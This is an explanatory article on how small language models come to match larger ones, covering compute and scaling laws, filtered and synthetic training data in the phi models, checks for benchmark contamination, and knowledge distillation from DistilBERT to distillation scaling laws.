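# Small models matching larger ones through curated data and distillation

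## What does it mean for a small model to match a larger one?

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described phi-1, a language model for Python code with 1.3 billion parameters. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval test. StarCoder, a code model twelve times the size of phi-1, solved 33.6%, and PaLM-Coder, more than four hundred times phi-1's size, solved 35.9%.

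A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In the early 2020s, developers improved these models chiefly by making them bigger, but much of the improvement in small models now comes from two other methods. Developers curate the training text, filtering it for quality or having another model write it. They also distil, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Bilibili, notes that models of one to three billion parameters have recently reached capabilities that once took far larger ones, and credits better data and much longer training. The significance of such a match depends on exactly what is equal and how one counts the resources used.

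### Parameters, tokens and training compute

The parameters of a model are the adjustable numbers inside its network, which training sets. Tokens are the units into which software cuts text before a model reads it, usually words or pieces of words. The collection of web pages that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* held 16.2 billion words, which made 22.9 billion tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, a good approximation is

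C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, 4N. Running a finished model takes only the forward part, so 2N per token. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

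### Scaling laws and the compute optimum

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or compute. The loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

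Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in size, data and compute, as long as none of the three is in short supply. The gains are steady but small. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and their fitted exponent implies that ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They are empirical, with no theorem to explain them, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that their slopes differ from one experimental setting to another.

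How should a developer divide a fixed budget between size and data? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on too little text. Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger N means a smaller D for the same compute. The loss is lowest at an intermediate point, called compute-optimal, near 20 tokens per parameter. Model size and data should grow at the same rate, so 100 times the compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. The ratio of 20 is not fixed, and *Chinchilla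 Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 result, cites later work in which better data lowered it.

Chinchilla was the test of this advice. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had read only 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute on a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Putting both models into the formula, with the coefficients fitted in 2022, shows where the difference lies:

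| Model | E | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.936 |

A model can outperform one four times its size without higher-quality data, because the larger model's developers trained it on too little data. Any comparison with an old large model has to account for this.

### Why small models train past the optimum

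Small models today are trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) checked 257 base models, which have been pretrained on text but not trained further. Among the dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below one billion parameters, 1,040 for those between one and ten billion, and 210 for those between ten and a hundred billion. This is usually called overtraining, an unfortunate term because the models keep improving.

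The compute optimum leaves out the compute needed to use the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) includes it, and looks for the way to reach a given loss with the least total compute, counting 6N FLOP for every training token and 2N for every token in use, where N is the number of parameters. If a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process two trillion tokens over its lifetime, a 7-billion-parameter model saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in use. The smaller model needs about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more training to reach the same loss, so the net saving is about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total.

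Allowing repeated attempts also favors smaller models. A 1-billion-parameter model can try a problem 70 times with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one attempt. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave all models the same amount of compute for attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best use of training compute then shifted far into overtraining, though the models in their experiments all had fewer than a billion parameters.

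The extra training text keeps helping. In Sardana and colleagues' runs, the loss of a 150-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though more slowly than a scaling law fitted at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios would predict.

All this makes "small" an ambiguous word. A model with one billion parameters and 6,800 tokens for each of them takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP to train, some 340 times the compute-optimal amount for its size. The same compute would train a model of about 18 billion parameters at 20 tokens each. If the small model then equals an older 18-billion-parameter one, it has saved nothing in training, and the whole saving is in use. (phi-1, at under 40 tokens per parameter, was cheap in both respects.)

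More text of the same kind may also help only up to a limit, because the size penalty does not shrink as data grows. With the 2022 coefficients, the penalty for a model of 1.3 billion parameters is 0.32, which is more than Chinchilla's two penalties combined. If the formula holds, no amount of that text would bring a model that small to Chinchilla's loss. This extrapolates well beyond the runs used to fit the formula, and Sardana and colleagues, who got quite different coefficients once they included very long runs, saw no sign of a plateau. Still, the formula suggests that when a small model matches one fifty times its size, better data or better methods are part of the reason.

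### Effective compute

On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, models built to the same recipe with increasing compute form a curve that rises to the right. A better way of filtering the training text reduces the compute needed to reach each level of capability, which shifts the curve to the left. The factor by which the required compute falls is the compute efficiency gain. The research organisation Epoch AI describes effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain.

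Suppose a new training recipe makes compute 5 times as effective and a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP. The effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the old recipe would need to produce an equally capable model. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is equivalent to going from a model of about 91 billion parameters to one of about 204 billion. A developer who wants only the capability that 10²⁴ FLOP gave under the old recipe can instead use 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Small models that match larger ones usually come from this second choice.

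Effective compute is always measured relative to a starting recipe, and treating the gain as a fixed shift assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, which they often aren't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to figures Epoch AI takes from the paper, the transformer's gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A gain measured on small runs may therefore overstate or understate the gain on large ones. The definition is also hard to apply when the gain comes from copying a stronger model that already exists.

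*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers' own techniques can change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61-fold. Small models are below the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, and the paper finds that technical progress has its largest effects there.

### Three senses of "match"

The graph's axis was labeled only "capability", and people who report that one model matches another may mean any of three measures.

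One sense of matching is equal loss on held-out text, meaning text kept out of training. Loss is smooth and takes little compute to measure, and among models with similar training data it is a good guide to other measures of performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that loss alone predicted scores on its downstream tests, regardless of model size or which of the study's methods was used to stretch the data. Loss is a less reliable guide when the training data differ. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that two training set-ups with similar loss on the same pretraining data do about equally well on many later tasks, but that changing the pretraining data changes the relation between loss and task performance. Curating the data is one such change. A model trained mostly on textbooks may predict ordinary web pages rather badly and still answer exam questions well.

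Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, so equal loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal ability. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what succeeds. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability, according to the summary of Kaplan's figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). In the same summary, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but also a lower index score, 137 against 149.

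A second measure is an equal score on one benchmark, which is how phi-1 matched larger models. A benchmark can test something people want a model to do, whereas loss averages over a whole body of text and measures no particular skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) chose MMLU over loss for this reason. Its modified 8-billion-parameter model reached the standard version's final score with about 30% fewer tokens, a compute efficiency gain of roughly 1.4 times. But if developers choose training text that resembles the test, the score will rise faster than the ability it is supposed to indicate. Phi-1's developers checked for this, but they also reported that the model specialized in Python and did much worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes.

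The most demanding measure is equal performance across a broad range of tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) approximates this by placing many benchmarks on a common scale. Curation makes broad equality hard for a small model to reach, because text chosen to teach one thing leaves less room for others, and a broad enough test will reveal what the developer left out. Broad equality is also hard to establish, because an average can hide failures. Chinchilla clearly beat the larger Gopher on MMLU, scoring higher in 51 of the 57 subjects, but it did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. There is also no complete list of tasks to test, so a new task could always show that two models thought to be equal are not.

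### The discovery claim

If a small model matched a much larger one across a broad range of tasks, one explanation would be the discovery claim, which holds that hard skills need large scale to be found first but that a small model can then hold them. If the claim is right, a large training run is mostly a search, and its results can afterwards go into a much smaller model that takes less compute to run. If it is wrong, the larger model's extra parameters do something that no choice of training text can replace, and the small model should fall short on some tasks. The claim also affects whose compute to count. phi-1 took only about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, but GPT-3.5, a much larger model, wrote the textbooks and exercises it was trained on, and the figure leaves out GPT-3.5's own training compute.

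## How do filtered and textbook-style data make a small model stronger?

GPT-3.5 wrote only about a seventh of phi-1's training data. The rest was ordinary code from the web, which the researchers improved mainly by discarding most of it.

### The phi-1 recipe

Gunasekar and colleagues began with two public collections of Python code, The Stack and StackOverflow, totaling more than 35 million files and 35 billion tokens. Much of this was poor teaching material. Many files made no sense without other files, many only defined constants or laid out buttons, and the real algorithms were often hard to find in long functions with little explanation.

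To find the useful files, the researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 of them by how much each would teach a student of basic coding. They then trained a much cheaper program, a classifier, to imitate the ratings. A small code model turned each file into a list of numbers representing its content, and the classifier predicted the rating from those numbers. The researchers ran the classifier on the whole collection and kept about 6 billion tokens.

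GPT-3.5 then generated just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks that combine explanations with code. A language model tends to produce repetitive text when given the same prompt many times, so the researchers varied the topic and the intended reader. GPT-3.5 also generated about 880,000 exercises, totaling about 180 million tokens. Each exercise gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, followed by the code.

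The model first made about eight passes over the filtered code and the textbooks, which gave a base model that solved 29% of HumanEval. Fine-tuning, a brief second stage of training on the narrower set of exercises, raised the score to phi-1's final 50.6%. Phi-1 also solved 55.5% of MBPP, another set of basic Python tasks. A version with only 350 million parameters, phi-1-small, still solved 45% of HumanEval.

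The researchers also trained 350-million-parameter models on parts of the data, which shows what each step added. On unfiltered code, the HumanEval score levelled off at 12.2%, even after 200 billion tokens. On filtered code, it reached 17.7% after about 75 billion. Adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%, and adding the exercises raised it to 45%. The exercises, less than 3% of the text, therefore added about 25 points, while the filter and the textbooks, which get most of the attention, together added about eight. The exercises also have the same format as HumanEval, in which a model reads a description of a function and completes it.

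How much compute did this save? Gunasekar and colleagues list phi-1's dataset as 7 billion tokens, but the eight passes bring the first stage to about 51 billion, and fine-tuning adds at most another 3 billion. That makes

6 × 1.3 billion × 54 billion ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, took about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 220 times as much as phi-1. Counting each of phi-1's tokens only once would wrongly give a ratio of 1,700. Even 220 overstates phi-1's efficiency advantage, because part of StarCoder's compute went to other programming languages, which neither HumanEval nor MBPP tests. Phi-1 leads StarCoder by 17 points on HumanEval but by less than three on MBPP.

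### From TinyStories to phi-4

The idea behind phi-1 came from TinyStories, a 2023 project in which Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained tiny models only on very simple stories written by GPT-4. To vary the stories, they asked GPT-4 to use random words from a fixed vocabulary in each one. A model with 10 million parameters learned to write coherent English this way, as Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) recall in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*.

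*Textbooks Are All You Need II* extended the approach from code to common sense. Its model, phi-1.5, has 1.3 billion parameters and performed about as well on language tasks as models five times its size. A comparison model trained only on filtered web text used just 15% of a large web dataset, yet it beat a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset. Filtering alone was therefore enough for common sense, but not for mathematics. The web-only model scored under 3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Llama 2 7B scored 14.6%, and phi-1.5, which was trained on synthetic text, did better than most non-frontier models of the time.

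Phi-2 doubled the model size to 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Microsoft Research announced that it matched or beat models up to 25 times larger, but the scores in the announcement were mixed. Phi-2 was far ahead of Llama 2 70B in coding (53.7 to 38.3) and behind it in the other four categories, though only slightly in common sense and mathematics.

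The recipe had become much more elaborate by phi-4. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 kinds of synthetic dataset. Models drafted, criticised and revised text, and automatic tests checked the code. Synthetic text supplied 40% of the training tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. The model went through the synthetic text almost 14 times and the filtered web text little more than once. The researchers repeated the synthetic text because of an experiment with a fixed number of training tokens, in which models that saw it 12 times did better on MMLU than models that saw it four times and used the rest of their tokens on fresh web pages.

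The same report also has the clearest evidence that synthetic text leaves out facts. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with phi-3-medium, the previous model of about that size. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of facts. When rewritten web pages made up half of the text, the TriviaQA gap fell to 7.7 points. The web has many facts about minor people and places, which a model writing exercises is unlikely to mention.

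Phi-4 also took a lot of compute to train. Pretraining its 14 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens took roughly 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2,000 times the compute of phi-1. Its small size saves compute only when the model is run.

### Rephrasing the web

A model that writes a textbook from scratch has to supply the facts itself, so it needs to be large, and its errors end up in the book. Rephrasing avoids this by giving the model a real web page to rewrite, for example as a clear article, a list of questions and answers, or a worked problem. The model takes the facts from the page and changes only their form.

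In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models to compare rephrased web text with synthetic textbooks. On large training sets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds raw web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on raw web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on raw web text, and training only on synthetic textbooks was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text settled near 30%. The best share of textbooks was often under 5% in smaller runs, which is hard to reconcile with the success of the phi models.

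Much of the difference probably comes from how each study measured its models. Kang and colleagues used loss on ordinary English text, leaving out code and mathematics, which puts models trained on textbooks at a disadvantage. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used 12 benchmarks instead and found a much higher optimum, between 60% and 80% synthetic text. Both groups agree that some web text has to stay. Niklaus and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 12.3 on the benchmarks when trained only on tutorials, and 14.3 when trained on half tutorials and half web text. The web text mainly restored common sense about everyday situations.

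*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports the largest gains. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its mixture of 40% rephrased text and 60% web text took 23 billion tokens to match the score the baseline reached after 180 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the new data also averaged 60.8%, compared with 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained for as long on Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks and stories.

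These figures need some discounting. The baseline in the 7.7-fold comparison was RedPajama, a web collection with little filtering, whereas DatologyAI rephrased pages it had already selected for quality. The figure therefore combines the gains from filtering and rephrasing. The saving was 2.7-fold against Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset from Nvidia. The company also sells this kind of curation and has not published its full method.

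The model that does the rephrasing can be surprisingly weak. Kang and colleagues got better text from an 8-billion-parameter model than from a 3-billion-parameter one, but no further improvement from a 70-billion-parameter one. Maini and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after 3 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues found that it levelled off at about 1 billion. In the Niklaus study, a 6.2-billion-parameter student model learned about as much from text rephrased by a 1-billion-parameter model as from text rephrased by a 27-billion-parameter one. A 1-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be passing on skills that only large models discover, so most of what makes rephrased text useful must already be in the original web page.

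### How much comes from data and how much from model design?

These comparisons all change the text but keep the model's design fixed. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers changed both. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe (the architecture and training method), from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public collection of text. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

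They trained combinations of recipes and collections at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text, and tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and used the scores to calculate the compute efficiency gain of each newer recipe and collection.

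At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, or about 1.51-fold per year. Six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, or about 1.24-fold per year.

The two kinds of improvement also seemed to work mostly independently. The researchers trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the data accounted for 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes chance, since each combination had only one run. It would be wrong to multiply the gains, though, because effects that add up in benchmark points do not necessarily multiply in compute. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives a 44-fold gain, but when the researchers measured the two improvements together, they found a 1.57-fold gain per year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

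The experiment used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training phi-1 took about 40 times as much compute. Many improvements in model design matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing or becoming impossibly slow, and that benefit would not appear in a run this small. Larger models may also gain less from filtering. They have more capacity to spare for mediocre text, and strict filtering leaves so little text that a long run would have to repeat it dozens of times.

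The choice of benchmarks also matters. The Pile, a 2020 collection rich in scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the ten tests contain little that such text would help with. UltraFineWeb used a filter trained to pick text that improves model performance, so some of the 12-fold gain may come from choosing text that suits tests like these. The experiment measured only the gain from selecting text better. It did not test synthetic data, so any gain from rephrasing would be additional.

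### Why better text helps

The simplest explanation is that good text contains less noise. A small model has few parameters, and those it uses to predict advertisements and boilerplate are not available for anything else. Phi-1's filter is good evidence for this, since it raised the score by five points without adding any text. Condensing text also helps. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web documents averaged 1,243 tokens and their Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708, though a limit of 1,024 tokens may account for part of the difference. To measure the effect of condensing alone, Maini and colleagues had a model only summarise web pages. The summaries improved the average score by 1.2 points over repeating the original pages. Their full method improved it by 4.9, so density explains perhaps a quarter of the gain.

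If noise hurts small models because their capacity is limited, the benefit of cleaner data should shrink as models grow, but the evidence is mixed. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerate less synthetic text, and that the advantage of adding textbooks seems to fade with size. Maini and colleagues found no such decline, with gains over RedPajama of 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 points at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Neither study tested models with more than 8 billion parameters.

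Synthetic text can also supply steps that people leave out. Abdin and colleagues give the example of a written solution that opens with the final answer. The writer worked the answer out first and moved it to the top, but a model trained to predict the next token has to produce it before any of the reasoning. A language model writes its solutions from left to right, so each token follows from the ones before it, and a student model can learn to take the same steps. This would explain why phi-1.5's web-only version showed common sense but could do almost no arithmetic.

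One result from Niklaus and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation well. They had two small models rewrite web pages as mathematical problems with solutions. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of a sample. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. But most of the benefit in this study was in reading comprehension and factual questions, so the result is weak evidence about harder reasoning, where missing steps should matter most.

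Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's advantage to variety. Out of 10,000 texts from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same word, whereas SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. A student model trained on a skill such as sorting a list in only one setting may learn the setting instead of the skill. To avoid this, TinyStories used random words and phi-1's textbooks varied the intended reader. Variety also seems to matter more as training goes on. Maini and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens and found that the benefit of a single style, such as questions and answers, levelled off or declined, while the benefit of a varied mixture kept growing. How the text is organised may matter too. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) found that synthetic textbooks planned as whole books worked better in a late stage of pretraining, though with only one training run per condition.

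Synthetic text may raise scores simply because it resembles the tests. Niklaus and colleagues had a model turn web pages into tables, each followed by a question and its answer. Training on this text raised the score on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, by almost 19 points. The score on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, fell from 9.3 to 7.7. They warn against mistaking data that shares a benchmark's format for better data.

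Some of this resemblance is useful outside tests, since people also use these models by asking them questions. Abdin and colleagues argue that if a fact appears only in web forums, a model will assign it a low probability in a conversation with a user, and that rewriting the fact in a conversational style makes it available there. But style alone seems to help little. When Maini and colleagues raised the share of natural conversation in the training text from under 4% to 50%, the average score rose by only 0.9 points.

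### Did the models just learn the tests?

The strongest form of resemblance between training data and a test is contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them get into the training text. Researchers suspected contamination in the phi models early on because their scores were so high for their size and a language model had generated much of their training text. GPT-3.5 might well have been trained on the coding benchmark HumanEval and generated exercises like those in it.

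Gunasekar and colleagues checked in several ways whether their training exercises overlapped with HumanEval. They searched for shared strings of 13 words and found four overlaps, all coincidences. They then removed exercises whose code resembled a HumanEval solution, up to 354,000 of the 880,000, and fine-tuned the model again. Its HumanEval score fell to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% that StarCoder reached with a helpful prompt. Colleagues who had not seen the exercises also wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the models' answers.

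The authors conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance. Their own numbers support a narrower conclusion:

| Test | phi-1 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| All 164 HumanEval problems | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| The 116 that resemble some exercise | 59.5% | 45.7% |
| The 48 that resemble none | 29.2% | 31.2% |
| 50 new problems, graded from 0 to 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

(StarCoder's HumanEval scores here are with the helpful prompt.)

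Phi-1's lead over StarCoder comes entirely from problems that resemble its exercises. Under each of four definitions of resemblance, the two models scored within about two points of each other on the remaining problems. They were practically equal on the 50 new problems, where phi-1-small, which beats StarCoder on HumanEval, scored below it at 0.45. The samples are small, and in a set of 48 problems a single one is worth about two points. Still, phi-1 is better described as equalling StarCoder at Python with about 1/220 of the compute, and surpassing it only on problems similar to its exercises.

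After fine-tuning on the exercises, phi-1 also became better at using Pygame and Tkinter, libraries for games and graphical interfaces that do not appear in the exercises. The exercises seem to have taught more than their own format by making it easier for the model to use what it had already learned in pretraining. The evidence is a handful of examples, not a measured score.

As an independent check, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems modelled on GSM8K. They paid people to write the problems without help from language models, and matched them to the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Under time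 pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old. A model that had learned grade-school arithmetic should therefore do as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K.

Frontier models did as well on the new problems as on the old ones, but the phi models scored lower on the new problems at almost every size and in almost every version. Phi-2 dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. The drop is far too small to account for Phi-2 matching the larger model.

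Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked questions are the whole cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen it, tended to show a larger drop, but the relation was loose and had clear exceptions. Developers can also fit a model to a test indirectly, by collecting training problems of the same kind or by keeping whichever version scores best. Neither requires copying a question, so the search for shared strings of words would not catch them.

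Abdin and colleagues gave phi-4 a harder test with new problems, from the American AMC competitions of November 2024. The competitions took place after they had collected all their training data, so phi-4 cannot have memorised the answers. They looked at the result only after fixing the model's settings. Averaged over four exam papers and 100 attempts, phi-4 scored higher than other models of its size and much larger frontier models that did not write out long reasoning before answering. However, it had trained on a great many problems of the same kind, so the result is better evidence of skill at competition mathematics than of reasoning in general.

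## How does a large model pass its skills to a smaller one?

Training phi-1 on exercises written by GPT-3.5 was a loose kind of distillation, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and phi-1 as the student. A developer can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, have the teacher write out solutions to problems the student should learn to solve, or use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts. These methods need different kinds of access to the teacher, and they fail in different ways.

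### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. In ordinary training, a model learns only from the token that came next. In distillation, the smaller model also learns from the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to all the other tokens. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that even the tiny probabilities are informative, because how a model ranks the wrong answers shows how it generalises. For example, an image classifier will almost never mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

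Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and a training text begins "The cat slept on the" and continues with "mat".

| Next token | Training text | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| sofa | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| equation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Both students give "mat" a probability of 0.70, so ordinary training gives them the same loss on this example, −ln 0.70, or 0.36. Distillation instead compares the whole columns, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the teacher's probability and qᵢ the student's. The divergence is zero for student A and 0.94 for student B.

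The two losses also push student B in different directions. In both cases, training changes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. Ordinary training therefore slightly lowers the logit for "sofa", even though student B already gives the word too low a probability, while distillation raises it strongly. Ordinary training would eventually correct the probability, after enough texts in which cats sleep on sofas.

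Well-trained networks are often so sure of one answer that the rest of the column is nearly zero and has almost no effect on the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided all the logits z by a number τ, called the temperature, before converting them:

pᵢ(τ) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

L = τ² Σᵢ pᵢ(τ) ln(pᵢ(τ)/qᵢ(τ))

At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the example become 0.567, 0.365 and 0.068, so "equation" now has a noticeable effect on the student's training. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller updates that softened probabilities produce. The student uses a temperature of 1 after training.

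A teacher's probabilities can convey patterns from examples the student never sees. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 3% of their recordings. With ordinary labels, it classified 44.5% of short stretches of sound correctly. With probabilities from a teacher trained on all the recordings, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on the full set. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train the student. After they adjusted the one number that set how readily it answered "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

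This method requires the most access to the teacher. The developer must have the teacher's weights or a service that returns its probabilities, and the two models should share a vocabulary so that each token has a counterpart.

### DistilBERT

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) reported an early success with language in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. BERT is a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. The researchers removed half of its layers, the successive stages of the network, and trained the rest to match BERT's probabilities on the text BERT had learned from. The resulting model had 66 million parameters, 40% fewer than BERT's 110 million, and ran 60% faster. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, it averaged 77.0, or 97% of BERT's 79.5.

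That average includes one large loss. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DistilBERT scored 59.9 and BERT 69.3. Guessing gives about 50, so the student lost roughly half of the teacher's lead over chance.

DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, but it also started with copies of BERT's layers. When Sanh and colleagues started it from random parameters instead, its average score fell by 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 points when they removed the part of the loss that matched BERT's probabilities.

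DistilBERT was trained on eight graphics processors for about 90 hours, or 720 processor-hours. It is sometimes credited with needing about 3% of the compute, but that figure compares it with RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT that took 24,576 processor-hours, and leaves out BERT's own training. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2022) tested whether distillation speeds up BERT's pretraining and found no case in which it did. Running the teacher alongside added 60% to the compute needed for each step, which cancelled the gain.

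### The distillation scaling law

The best evidence on when probability matching is worthwhile for modern language models comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which worked best. The law they fitted predicts a student's loss to within about 1%.

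A student's loss, L_S, depends on its number of parameters N_S, the number of tokens D_S it trains on, and the teacher's loss L_T. The teacher's size and training matter only through L_T. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if their losses are equal, and the small one takes less compute to run. The law is

L_S = L_T + m × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

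m = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

The bracket with N_S and D_S has the same penalties for size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with newly fitted constants. L̃_S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants, and d₁ is the ratio of teacher loss to L̃_S at which the behaviour changes.

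The multiplier m grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to reproduce. To use invented numbers, suppose the teacher's loss is 2.4 and the student's is 0.10 higher, at 2.50. If the teacher's loss drops to 2.3, the difference might grow to 0.15, for a student loss of 2.45. If the teacher's loss drops again to 2.2 and the difference reaches 0.30, the student's loss is back at 2.50. The capacity gap is this effect, in which a stronger teacher produces a worse student beyond some point.

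Earlier work treated the capacity gap between teacher and student as a matter of size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues show that this rule is a special case that holds when the teachers are compute-optimal. In general, the gap depends on how well each model can learn, which includes how long it is trained.

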